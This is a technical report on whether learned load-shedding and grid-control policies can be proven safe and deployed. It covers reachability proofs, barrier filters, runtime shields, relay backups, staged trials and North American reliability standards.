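Reachability analysis starts from a set of states instead of one. In the frequency equation with u = 0, if the frequency deviation ω starts between −0.02 and 0.02 and w can be anything from −0.11 to −0.09, then after 0.1 seconds ω is between about −0.042 and about 0.002. The program repeats this calculation for every step and adds a margin for its own approximations. If the resulting tube of states never contains a forbidden value, no trajectory of the model can reach one. If the tube contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the margins may have made the tube wider than the set of real trajectories.

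*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, June 2026) combines this method with a barrier filter. Its survey lists earlier reachability studies of networks with 14 and 30 buses, none of which had a safety filter in operation. Its model keeps the network equations that determine voltage, which many earlier barrier methods removed to simplify the problem. The filter adjusts the targets of exciters, which control generator voltage, and governors, which control turbine power.

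These devices respond with a delay, so the filter's command does not appear in the first derivative of h. The researchers have to differentiate the frequency barrier three times before the command appears, and the voltage barrier four times on one test network and five on the other. Calculating these derivatives takes most of the filter's computing time.

The two networks were a standard two-area system with four generators and the 39-bus network with ten. The reachability program certified one event on each:

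| | Two-area system | 39-bus network |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Load rises 2% in 0.4 s | Load rises 2% in 0.8 s |
| Quantity certified | Voltage at four generator buses | Speed of ten generators |
| Time covered | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Permitted range | 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. | Within 0.5 Hz of normal |
| Smallest margin | 0.013 p.u. | 0.40 Hz |

Both proofs allow the load to differ from its planned path by up to 1%. Albustami and colleagues first considered every load path within their bounds on how quickly load can change, but on the two-area system those bounds would have allowed the load to grow to about 4,000 times its normal level. A narrow band around a forecast is more realistic, but the proof then does not cover larger forecast errors. The last forecast in the 300-bus adaptation method may be wrong by 1 to 2%.

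The certified events are much milder than an emergency. On the 39-bus network, frequency could move by at most 0.1 hertz. The network's ordinary governors kept frequency within that limit even after the loss of a generator, so the filter did nothing in that simulation.

The filter still helped in more severe events, where it could not guarantee safety. When load on the 39-bus network rose by 20% in two seconds, the simulation without the filter collapsed after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, it ran for the full 3.8 seconds, though some voltages left the permitted range. In a milder case, with a 15% rise, the filter reduced the worst violation by a factor of 5.6. The exciters had too little room to adjust, so no permitted command could satisfy the barrier condition, and the filter had to relax it. In such cases, it is impossible to prove that voltage stays within limits.

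The 39-bus reachability calculation took about eight minutes, or four seconds for each of 125 steps. That is far too slow during an emergency, but the calculation can be done beforehand. The filter has to run online. In the two 39-bus voltage cases it averaged 7 and 15 milliseconds per step, within its 20-millisecond limit, but its slowest steps took 38 and 87 milliseconds. A load-shedding controller that acts every 100 milliseconds could tolerate such peaks on a network of this size.

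The theory covers only smooth behaviour between switching events. Albustami and colleagues represent the loss of a generator by joining two smooth models, one for before the loss and one for after. They exclude limiters, which stop a device from exceeding its rating, and choose scenarios in which limiters would not act. This is a serious gap for voltage emergencies, because generators often reach their reactive power limits in them. Load shedding is also a switching event, and a policy that can open breakers at 46 buses every tenth of a second could require a new model at every step.

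The experiments used the generators' existing controllers and no learned policy, but the method could also cover one. Where the filter might act, the reachability program allows for any command within set limits instead of predicting the filter's commands. A proof obtained this way would hold for a neural network confined to the same limits, though wider limits would widen the tube.

### Checking a neural network's outputs

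Neural-network verification checks whether any input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. This is possible because the most common networks are built from simple parts, such as the ReLU unit, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier can represent each ReLU unit exactly with a variable that is either 0 or 1, then search for the worst output. The answer is exact, but the number of combinations of 0s and 1s grows quickly with the size of the network.

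A faster method encloses each unit between straight lines and passes the bounds from layer to layer. The bounds can be loose. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums gives a crude bound of 2, but the true maximum is 1 because the two units are never positive together. Splitting the range at zero lowers the bound to 1, since one unit is always zero in each half. Verifiers repeat such splits until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

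In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to networks that predict the cheapest safe settings for a grid from its loads. They considered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of normal, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They also trained a second group of networks with a penalty that included the calculated worst-case bounds.

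| Network that predicts voltages, 793 buses | Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proven upper limit on the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.01 p.u. | 53.0 p.u. |
| Training with worst-case bounds | 0.05 p.u. | 0.35 p.u. |

The true worst case is between the two figures in each row. A violation of 53 times the normal voltage is not a realistic prediction, and much of that number probably comes from loose bounds. The drop to 0.35 is therefore partly due to the second network being easier to verify. Training time rose from about 20 hours to 28. A possible violation of 0.35 p.u. would still be unacceptable in operation, and Giraud and colleagues agree that it may need to come down further. On the 57-bus grid, the second network had no line-flow violations for any load in the range.

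The same tools could check some properties of a load-shedding policy without a model of the grid. A utility might ask for proof that the policy sheds nothing when every voltage is between 0.97 and 1.03 p.u. and all load is connected. The 300-bus policy, with two hidden layers of 64 units, is smaller than the 793-bus predictor, which has three layers of 250, so size should not be an obstacle. If the policy carries information from earlier steps, the proof would have to cover every value its memory could hold. The proof would rule out shedding on a healthy grid but not needless shedding after a fault, when voltages briefly leave that range.

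### Why a feedback loop is harder to verify

A verifier has to follow a static prediction through the neural network only once. To prove that voltage recovers, it also has to follow the grid's response to each action, because that response changes the measurements used to choose the next action. An eight-second event has 80 of these rounds of action and response. If the margins in the calculation widened the range of possible voltages by 5% per round, the range would end up about 50 times as wide. Giraud and colleagues leave constraints that link one moment to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output, to future work.

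With a Lyapunov function, a verifier doesn't have to follow the whole event. If it can prove that the function decreases in a single step from every state in a region, and that trajectories cannot leave the region, then the system is stable for any number of steps. This can still be hard. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* that deciding whether a feedback loop is stable is in general NP-hard, even if the controller has only one neuron, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

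Some cases may still be manageable. Detailleur and colleagues describe each ReLU unit exactly with polynomial conditions, then use optimization to search for a Lyapunov function. Their method requires the system's equations to be polynomial, so engineers would first have to rewrite or approximate the sine terms in a grid model.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026), Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. They divided the region of possible states into cells and proved that the function falls over time in each one. The whole process typically took a few minutes. Their examples were an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables, and the controllers had 177 parameters. They assumed that the equations of motion were known exactly,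 and they left a small area around the steady state out of the proof because the function falls too slowly there to check reliably.

Using cells becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Dividing each of two variables into ten ranges gives 100 cells. The ten generators of the 39-bus network have at least 20 variables, an angle and a speed for each generator. Dividing those 20 the same way would give 10²⁰ cells, before counting any motors. The 300-bus policy also has roughly 400 times as many weights as the controllers in these examples.

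### From 39 buses to thousands

The Texas load-shedding policy controls a simulated grid with more than 3,000 buses, far more than any of the proofs about dynamic behaviour have been shown to cover:

| Method | What it establishes | Largest example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety term in training | Better results in the simulated faults | 39 buses |
| Lyapunov-based frequency policy | Stability in a simplified model | 39 buses |
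| Barrier filter with reachability | Limits hold during a 2% load rise | 39 buses |
| Verification of static predictions | An upper limit on errors for a range of loads | 793 buses |
| Verification of a neural controller in a loop | Stability within a region | 2 state variables |

The proof for the Lyapunov-based frequency policy sets a condition on each controller separately and does not depend on the number of buses. The simulation used 39 buses, but the proof would apply equally to a grid of 3,000. Its limitation is the simple model, which assumes constant voltages and no line losses.

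The barrier filter uses a more realistic model but scales badly. Before the filter can run, a program has to derive its equations symbolically. This took seconds for the two-area system, which has about 60 algebraic variables, and minutes for the 39-bus network, which has about 170. For a 140-bus network with about 600, the program did not finish in a practical time. A 3,000-bus grid has at least 6,000 such variables, since each bus has a voltage magnitude and an angle. If the derivation time grew with the cube of the number of variables, a grid that size would take months.

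Albustami and colleagues suggest dividing a large grid into parts, proving limits for each, and combining the results. This suits voltage problems, which are mostly local. However, each proof would have to allow for everything neighbouring parts might do, and broad assumptions about their behaviour could make the result too cautious to be useful.

Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, try to make Lyapunov functions easier to scale by training one small neural network for each type of component and combining the outputs. The same networks can then serve grids of different sizes and layouts. They check the result partly by searching for counterexamples, which they then use in training. A search that relies on sampling provides evidence that the function is valid, but not proof.

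Han and colleagues address another weakness of learned Lyapunov functions, which is that existing ones may tolerate changes in a grid's parameters but become invalid when its layout changes. Relays normally clear a fault by opening a line, so a proof for the intact network could no longer apply once the emergency starts. A utility could prepare a separate proof for each outage, but at eight minutes each, the reachability calculations for the 39-bus network's 46 lines and transformers would take about six hours. That would cover only one operating condition and one outage at a time, and a new forecast could require repeating the whole set.

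Even a complete set of proofs would hold only for the equipment in the model. If the model omits a relay, the proofs would guarantee nothing about what happens after that relay trips.

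## Adding runtime checks and a backup

Once a fault occurs, software can still check each action the policy proposes, and other equipment can act if the policy fails. For load shedding, any check must fit within the 0.09 seconds that the policy leaves free in each step. A runtime shield is a check that can block or change an action before it reaches the grid. The barrier filters for frequency are one kind of shield, but some are much simpler.

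### Limits and action masks

The simplest check is a fixed limit. The 300-bus and Texas policies can shed at most 20% of a bus's original load in one step, regardless of the measurements. But a faulty policy that shed the maximum at every step would still disconnect all of the bus's load in half a second, so a utility would also want to limit the total load shed.

An action mask rules out certain actions in certain situations. Huang and colleagues built the voltage-recovery requirements into the Texas policy as a mask that filters out unnecessary shedding. Du, Huang and colleagues introduced the technique in *Physics-Informed Evolutionary Strategy Based Control for Mitigating Delayed Voltage Recovery* (2022) and tested it on the 300-bus network. Applying the mask takes almost no time because it involves comparing a few hundred voltages with a curve.

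The training program can adjust such a mask, so the mask is not an independent check. In related work on disconnecting generators, Hossain, Mahapatra and colleagues (2023) train the mask together with the policy, so an error in the simulator could cause errors in both. The Texas policy shed load needlessly in 48 test scenarios despite its mask.

Engineers could instead write a fixed mask and test it separately, but a good rule is hard to find. A mask that forbids shedding while every voltage meets the required curve would block early shedding at a bus stuck at 0.75 p.u. with stalled motors, because the curve requires only 0.70 p.u. for the first third of a second. A mask that allows shedding whenever any voltage is below 0.95 p.u. would permit early action, but also needless shedding after many harmless faults. Neither rule would help if the policy shed too little.

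### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Another kind of check looks for conditions unlike those in training and hands control to a different method when it finds them. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tests this on a controller that sets generators, batteries and other devices on a local network once an hour. Several neural networks each predict the range of total rewards that could follow the policy's action. If the networks disagree, they probably had little similar training data. The score is

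U = (1/B) Σ W(Pᵦ, P̄)²,

where B is the number of predictions, Pᵦ is one of them, P̄ is their average and W measures the distance between two predicted ranges. If each prediction were a single number, U would be the ordinary variance. Predictions of −95, −100 and −105 would give a score of about 17, and predictions of −40, −100 and −160 would give 2,400.

Given one familiar and one unfamiliar case, Zhang's detector scored the unfamiliar one higher 97 to 99% of the time. Four standard novelty detectors did almost as well, at about 97%, but their scores were poor predictors of which unfamiliar cases would worsen the policy's performance. The rank correlation between their scores and the policy's loss of reward was about −0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For Zhang's detector, the correlation was 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with extra violations of the network's limits.

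One of those standard detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average of familiar data, relative to the data's normal variation. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses the same distance for a particle accelerator. When the beam looks unfamiliar, the system switches from a learned controller to one that needs no model. Such a switch depends on a good backup, and in Zhang's test the backup was a conventional optimizer.

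Even with that optimizer, a more cautious threshold meant using it more often. Zhang set the threshold to catch 90% of the calibration cases in which the policy had done badly. The system then used the optimizer in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the policy's excess violations in the critical cases. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the optimizer's use to 61.5% of episodes and the share of excess violations removed to 88%.

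A load-shedding controller can't use such an optimizer as its backup because model predictive control is too slow. Its backup would have to be the fixed relays, so an unfamiliar condition justifies switching only if the learned policy is likely to do worse than the relays.

False alarms add to the problem. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar cases, Zhang's best detector also flagged about 6% of familiar ones. If one case in 100 were unfamiliar, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

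Software can do much of this checking before a fault by comparing the current loads, generation and network layout with the training conditions every few minutes. Checking each action during the emergency is harder because it uses some of the time available to respond. In the smaller of his two tests, Zhang used five networks with four random variations of each, or 20 predictions per action. If each prediction took 0.009 seconds, as long as one load-shedding decision, running them one after another would take 0.18 seconds, so they would have to run in parallel.

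### Simulating an action before allowing it

A shield can also simulate the proposed action and block it if the result looks unsafe. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, applies two quick calculations to a policy that adjusts 48 generators on a 140-bus network to control frequency. The first estimates the flow on every line:

new flows = measured flows + H × change in generation,

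where H is a table of how much each line's flow changes when a generator's output changes. This takes about 2 milliseconds. For changes of up to 300 MW, the estimate was never wrong by more than about 3 MW in the main accuracy test.

The second calculation models all the generators as one and simulates one second of their frequency in less than a millisecond. If the simulated frequency falls below 59.4 hertz or changes faster than 0.5 hertz per second, the shield rejects the action and ordinary automatic generation control takes over. The whole cycle, including the policy, takes about 10 milliseconds on average.

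In the main test, Shamseldein reduced the grid's inertia to imitate a grid with more wind power, and the shield rejected about 1% of actions. When he restored the original inertia, the shield rejected 99.9%, which left the learned controller with almost nothing to do. More inertia should make frequency easier to control, so these rejections mainly indicate that the policy did not suit the grid.

Shamseldein reports that the grid stayed within its limits after these handovers, but the simulation balances supply and demand at every step, which keeps frequency near 60 hertz under any controller. There is also little evidence on line outages, because the power-flow solver found a solution for only one of the 20 he tried. The shield does not check for voltage collapse, and merging the generators hides any oscillation between regions.

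A load-shedding shield would need to simulate voltages and motors, which takes longer:

| Check | Problem it can catch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit or mask | Excessive shedding, or shedding on a healthy grid | Almost none |
| Unfamiliarity score | Conditions unlike those in training | None during the event if done beforehand |
| Line-flow estimate | Overloaded lines | About 2 ms |
| Simulation with one merged generator | A dangerous fall in frequency | Under 1 ms |
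| Conventional simulation of the next 1.5 s | Voltage that fails to recover | Roughly 450 to 750 ms |

The last row is scaled down from the 3 to 5 seconds that a conventional simulator took to calculate ten seconds of grid behaviour on networks with up to 48 generators. Shamseldein also considers full simulation too slow for real-time control. A learned simulator such as DynGridFM would be fast enough, but it would also need to be trained on load shedding, and the shield would then depend on a second neural network.

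### A shield tested on line overloads

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) compares four versions of a controller that disconnects power lines to relieve overloads. The versions use either an ordinary policy or a hierarchical one, which chooses broader goals for the network layout, each with and without a safety shield. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the shield cancels the action and the controller does nothing.

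Malik trained the policies on a 14-bus network and tested them there with forced line outages, in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. He then moved them without retraining to what the paper calls a 118-bus grid:

| Version | Steps survived after outages, 14 buses | Vetoes per episode | Steps survived, larger grid | Peak line loading, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 0 | 200 | 88% |
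| Ordinary policy and shield | 158 | 23.6 | 200 | 91% |
| Hierarchical policy | None given | None given | 200 | 98% |
| Hierarchical policy and shield | 200 | 0.25 | 200 | 87% |

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, which is the best evidence here that it helps. But peak loading after the outages still averaged 114% of the lines' limits with the shield, because doing nothing does not relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded.

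With the shield, the hierarchical policy survived all 20 episodes, but the shield intervened only five times in total, so the policy itself probably accounts for most of the improvement. Testing the hierarchical policy without the shield would have settled this, but the outage results don't include that test. Twenty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

On the larger grid, all four versions lasted the full 200 steps, so the test provides no evidence that a shield improves survival there. The hierarchical policy did have lower peak loading with a shield than without one. The test probably used five episodes, the paper's default. The grid may also have had fewer than 118 buses, since the paper lists only 59 lines and connecting 118 buses takes at least 117.

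None of this tests a shield during a voltage collapse. Overloaded lines usually allow minutes to respond, and Malik's shield checks only line loading. A one-step lookahead would also be too short for load shedding, where a step lasts 0.1 seconds and the benefit may take a second or more to appear. A veto that makes the controller do nothing would be especially risky in a voltage collapse, because the collapse would continue. A useful shield would also have to order more shedding when the policy proposes too little.

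### Keeping the relays as a backup

The Texas project uses the existing under-voltage relays as a backup. Huang and colleagues let the learned controller act first and give the relays a longer delay, though they don't say how long. If the controller restores the voltage in time, the relays' timers reset; otherwise, the relays shed load by their usual rule. The training simulations include these relays so that the controller can learn to work alongside them.

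The main strength of this arrangement is that it doesn't need to diagnose the failure. Each relay measures the voltage at its own bus and needs no signal from the learned controller or other substations. Software that switches between controllers would have to determine which one is reliable, so it would have the same problem as the detectors of unfamiliar conditions.

PNNL's final project report describes a hybrid that does include switching. The team tested it on a 2,000-bus Texas grid, using 110 operating conditions and 20 extreme faults, and later on a real 20,000-bus system. The report says the Texas tests met the project's goals, but it doesn't state how often the backup acted or succeeded.

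### How much time a silent failure costs

A silent failure is one that triggers no alarm. For example, the controller's measurements might freeze at their pre-fault values, so the policy keeps receiving normal voltage readings and sheds no load.

Suppose a fault clears and leaves a bus at 0.75 p.u. until some load disconnects. A working policy would order the first shedding after 0.1 seconds. With the relay settings from the experiments, the timer for voltage below 0.80 p.u. would expire first, after 0.5 seconds. The table leaves out the time for communication and for breakers to open.

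| Relay delay | First load disconnected | Time lost | Recovery deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, as in the experiments | 0.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 and 0.9 p.u. |
| 1.5 s, one second longer | 1.5 s | 1.4 s | All three |
| 3 s, the low end of WECC's typical range | 3 s | 2.9 s | All three |
| 10 s, the high end of that range | 10 s | 9.9 s | All three |

Communication delays would slow the policy somewhat, so the real loss would be a little smaller. With a 10-second delay, the relay would act two seconds after the eight-second training events end.

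A partial failure could last even longer. Suppose the policy sheds some load and the voltage settles at 0.92 p.u. The standard requires 0.95, but the highest relay threshold in the experiments is 0.90, so the backup would never act.

A regular signal from the controller could reveal some failures sooner. If the controller sent one every 0.1 seconds, the relays could return to their fast settings after three missed signals. They would lose no further time if their timers had been running since the fault. Checking for missed signals would catch a crashed program, but not one that keeps sending signals while it reads frozen voltages. The relays could detect that failure only from the voltage at their own buses.

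### Conflicts, lost communications and late backups

The learned controller and the relays can also both shed load in response to the same voltage drop. Suppose a bus has 200 MW of load and its voltage has been below 0.90 p.u. for 1.4 seconds. The controller sheds 40 MW, which would be enough to restore the voltage, but the relay's timer expires at 1.5 seconds, before the voltage has risen above 0.90 p.u. The relay then sheds another 40 MW, and the voltage may overshoot.

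A policy trained with the relays can learn to act early enough to avoid this. However, the reward has to count the load that the relays shed, or the policy could improve its score by letting them shed load in its place. The policy also depends on the relays' settings, so changing a timer means testing the policy again.

The North American standard *Reliability Standards-PRC-010-1* already requires the 60-month reassessment of under-voltage load shedding to cover how the load shedding works with other protection and control systems. A policy that adapts every hour could change 43,800 times between two reassessments.

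Lost communications affect the learned controller much more than the relays. If the Texas policy's commands reached Houston but not Dallas, the relays in Dallas could still act on their own. Measurements of connected load would help the controller detect that its commands had failed, if those measurements still arrived. Time stamps would identify old readings, but the controller would still need a rule for how many values can be missing before it stops.

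If the relays returned to their fast settings whenever they lost contact with the controller, they would protect the grid when the controller failed. But a brief communications fault could then cause the relays and the controller to shed load at the same time.

The relay delay has to be longer than a normal recovery under the policy, so that the relays don't interfere, and short enough that shedding can still save the grid. Suppose a successful recovery takes up to 0.8 seconds to pass the relay's threshold. If shedding still works after two seconds, a delay of 1.2 seconds leaves some margin on both sides. But if shedding no longer works after 0.7 seconds, no delay meets both conditions.

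Real relay settings make such a gap plausible. According to EE T&D, WECC favours delays of several seconds in its guidelines and asks designers to coordinate the relays with the low voltage that stalled air conditioners cause. Relays that do not act until a stalled-motor event is over may be a poor backup for a controller meant to shorten it.

Engineers could find the longest useful delay by rerunning the test scenarios with the policy switched off and the relays set to act later each time. They should do this for many operating conditions, because a delay that works on a mild day may be too long during a heat wave. The Texas paper reports no such test, so it provides little evidence about how well the relays would take over.

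A backup that only sheds load also cannot correct every mistake. It can add to the policy's shedding, but it cannot reconnect customers the policy disconnected needlessly or lower a voltage that is already too high. Limits and masks have to prevent those errors before the breakers open.

### What the operator can decide

Having operators verify the policy's actions, as Huang and colleagues suggest in their 300-bus paper, is unrealistic during an emergency, even if a person had to approve only the first action. If the controller waited two seconds for that approval, all three recovery deadlines would pass.

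Shamseldein argues that falling inertia is leaving operators too little time to think through corrective action. On his proposed scale of grid autonomy, humans approve settings at level 2 of 5. He puts his own controller at level 4, where software acts alone within a defined range and switches to a fixed method if it predicts a violation. Load shedding within half a second has to work in much the same way.

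There is little direct evidence about how operators would use such a controller's advice. The 300-bus paper supports its claim only with computing times. Huang and colleagues leave collaboration between operators and AI agents to future research, and Malik calls for studies with operators in the loop. It is therefore unknown whether operators would notice a bad recommendation, or whether frequent false alarms would lead them to ignore a correct warning.

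Operators can still make useful decisions before a fault. They can arm the controller when grid conditions are within the range it has passed tests for, and exclude feeders that supply hospitals. They can also limit the total load it may shed, though a fixed limit is hard to choose. In two published Texas examples, the policy shed about 1,300 MW and 1,700 MW to meet the voltage standard. A limit of 1,500 MW would have allowed the first response but cut the second short, leaving any further shedding to the relays.

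Operators can also disable the controller, for instance when important measurements are missing or a detector indicates that the grid has moved far from the training conditions. The relays must return to their faster settings at the same time, or the grid would have slower protection than it had before the utility installed the controller.

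## Deciding whether the controller may act on a real grid

No public report describes a learned controller shedding load on a real grid in an emergency. Before a utility allowed this, its engineers would have to test the controller with real measurements and equipment. In North America, an outside organisation would also have to approve the controller under rules written for much simpler logic.

### From simulation to full authority

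A utility can increase the controller's authority in stages. No standard prescribes the conditions in this table, but they follow from the weaknesses that simulation leaves open:

| Stage | What allows the next stage | What sends the controller back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded events | Sensible first commands in past emergencies, and none after harmless faults | Shedding after a fault from which the grid recovered unaided |
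| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Commands arrive in time, even with late or missing data | A missed deadline, or a failure that the backup doesn't cover |
| Running beside the grid without acting | A full high-risk season with no needless commands | A needless command, or frequent conditions outside the tested range |
| Advice to operators | Planners agree with its intended responses, or can explain why theirs differ | A response that nobody can justify |
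| Limited action | Real voltages respond to shedding as the simulator predicted | Needless shedding, or a recovery outside the predicted range |
| Full action | Regular reviews find no new weakness | A changed network, new equipment or a failed review |

In a replay, engineers feed the policy the voltages recorded during a past disturbance and examine its commands. The recording reflects real motors, relays and measurement errors, which a simulator may get wrong. However, a replay fairly tests only the first command to shed load. The recorded voltages stay low afterwards because nobody shed that load at the time, so the policy keeps responding to an emergency that its own action might have ended. To judge later commands, engineers have to reconstruct the event in a simulator and continue it from the first command.

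Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the actual control computer, communication links and relays to a grid simulator that runs in real time. They measure the delays that the published computing times leave out. The slowest commands matter more than the average. If one command in 10,000 arrived late, about one in 125 eight-second emergencies would include a late command.

Next, the controller can run beside the grid, receiving live measurements while its commands go to a log instead of the breakers. At ten decisions a second, it would make about 315 million decisions a year, nearly all of them on a healthy grid. That is a good test for false alarms, but even a controller that shed load needlessly about once a year on average, as the Texas policy's error rate implies, would have a 36% chance of no false alarms in a given year.

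Real emergencies would be scarcer, though not everywhere. Southern California Edison's network, which had 37 delayed recoveries in 2006, would have been a good place for such a trial. The trial's log would have the same limitation as a replay, because the grid would not respond to the controller's commands.

Advice on load shedding has to reach operators before the emergency. Every few minutes, software could simulate the most dangerous faults under current conditions and list how much load the controller would shed after each, and where. Planners could compare the list with their own studies. If the controller would shed 400 MW after a fault they had found harmless, they could investigate before anyone lost power.

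Limited action is the first test of whether real motors respond as the simulated ones do. The utility might connect a few feeders to the controller, cap the total load it can shed at 50 MW, and leave the existing relays unchanged. The controller would have time to act first where those relays wait 3 to 10 seconds, as is typical in the western United States. Engineers could then compare the rise in voltage with the simulator's prediction. If shedding 40 MW raised the voltage by 0.01 p.u. when the simulator had predicted 0.03, they should return the controller to the simulator, because every earlier test result would be in doubt.

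### The HADREC project

HADREC, the PNNL project behind most of the load-shedding experiments, brought this work closest to use in an American control room. It ran from August 2019 to November 2022 with funding from ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research. Google helped develop the training software, the utility PacifiCorp supplied models and data, and V&R Energy supplied commercial software for monitoring grids.

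The team trained its first large controller on a 2,000-bus model of Texas in 2020. By August 2021 it had tested its algorithms on a 20,000-bus model of the western United States, and three months later it tested the hybrid of learned and rule-based control on a network of the same size. The project also built simulations of two other emergency actions: dynamic braking, which briefly adds load to slow generators down, and controlled islanding, which splits a grid into parts that can survive separately.

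In 2022 the team connected the controller to V&R's linear state estimator, a program that corrects bad readings by comparing measurements from around the grid with the network equations. This is useful because the published Texas test did not include faulty data. The team tried the controller with both the original control-room data and the estimator's output, but PNNL's final report includes no results for either.

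The report's headline results from the PacifiCorp tests are improvements of about 20% in response time and 70% in "tripped generator output", both compared with "today's industrial application". PNNL doesn't identify that application or say how many cases it compared. The 20% is also hard to reconcile with the report's statement that the technology cuts response time from minutes to seconds. Cutting it from two minutes to five seconds would be a 96% improvement, so the 20% probably comes from a comparison with a scheme that is already automatic.

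The 70% presumably means that the grid lost 70% less generation. That would be a large gain, but it concerns power plants rather than customers, so it does not confirm the 26% reduction in load shedding on the synthetic Texas grid. Confidentiality agreements with PacifiCorp limited which results the team could publish, which may explain some of the missing detail.

HADREC used real operating conditions, but the team generated the fault events itself. The final report lists no hardware-in-the-loop test, trial on live measurements or live control. The team released its training code and simulator as open-source software and wrote a plan for commercializing the technology. The report's entry for follow-on funding is "N/A".

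### Learned voltage control in a Chinese control centre

A learned controller for a slower task has reached a working control centre. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype at Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of China's State Grid, that exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes. The prototype is designed to keep voltages within limits and reduce the power lost in transmission, without overloading any line.

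The policy chooses an action in less than 20 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for load shedding. But its five-minute step is 3,000 times as long as a load-shedding controller's, so an operator has time to inspect a recommendation and a conventional program has time to check it. The prototype also continues to train periodically after its initial offline training, which is much less dangerous when its actions are routine adjustments to a healthy grid.

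The evidence for the deployed controller's performance comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. We know from the paper's summary that the company installed the software and linked it to live data, but not whether its commands reached equipment without a person's approval. The deployment is good evidence that a learned controller can work with control-room software, but it provides almost no evidence about how one would handle stalled motors.

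### What grid operators and funders want from AI

ERCOT, which operates the real Texas grid, uses machine learning mainly for forecasting. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that predict the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, as well as a tool in development that looks for errors behind unusual market prices. The paper also lists many possible future uses, none of which is automatic emergency control. The closest is a language model that would recommend actions to operators, such as load shedding.

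ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining its results. It also has scattered, incomplete data and few staff with the right training. NERC's cybersecurity standards limit its use of cloud computing, and it worries about the cost of buying supercomputers. These last two obstacles directly affect advance training, because an operator that wanted to train a new policy every day would need either cloud computing or a supercomputer.

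PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, has been similarly cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the technology has enormous potential that operators are unlikely to realise overnight. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022. The group's report, finished in 2024, covers problems such as data overload and the mental load on operators.

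Utilities' priorities were much the same in October 2026. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that they are held back from using it more widely because they cannot audit its outputs. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. With a pre-trained load-shedding policy, a utility can fairly easily reconstruct what the network read and did. If it keeps the measurements and the exact weights, it can run the network again and get the same command. Explaining why the network chose that command is much harder.

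American funding also favours planning and advice. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science, had 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), but only some concern power grids. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes funding for grid operations, faster studies of new grid connections, and real-time support for operators. One of the grid projects is a scenario-planning tool meant to speed up infrastructure planning (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). Such a tool might help designers choose training scenarios, but it would not act in an emergency.

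### Binding rules in North America

Regulators already distinguish a central load-shedding controller from separate relays. In 2015 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a definition of undervoltage load shedding programmes that excludes central control (*Revisions to Emergency Operations Reliability Standards*, Federal Register, 2015). Central schemes count as remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions and automatically correct them, for instance by disconnecting generators or customers. A learned controller is probably a remedial action scheme too, because its designers decide in advance that it should respond to low voltage after a fault, even though they do not decide each response.

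The applicable NERC standard is *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). It is legally binding in the United States because FERC approved it under the Federal Power Act, according to the Federal Register's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). It is stricter in several ways than the standard for separate relays:

| | Separate undervoltage relays | Central load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The planner evaluates the programme | An outside reliability coordinator reviews and approves the scheme |
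| After it operates | Assessment within 12 months | Analysis within 120 days |
| Regular reassessment | At least every 60 months | At least every five years |
| Functional test | Not in this standard | At least every six years, or 12 for schemes with limited impact |

A reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, normally has four months to review a new scheme. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service. NERC chose this reviewer because it can see how a scheme would affect neighbouring areas and is less likely than the owner to have a conflict of interest. The controller would need this approval to take even limited action on the grid. It would probably not need approval to run beside the grid or only give advice, because nothing would act automatically.

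The most demanding requirement is that the grid must remain stable, with no cascade and with voltages inside their limits, if any single component fails and triggers the scheme by mistake. If a broken control computer ordered the maximum shedding at all 258 of the Texas policy's buses, the grid would lose at least 2,580 MW of load in a tenth of a second and 12,900 MW in half a second. The utility would need a separate device to limit the total, or a second computer that had to confirm the order before any breaker opened.

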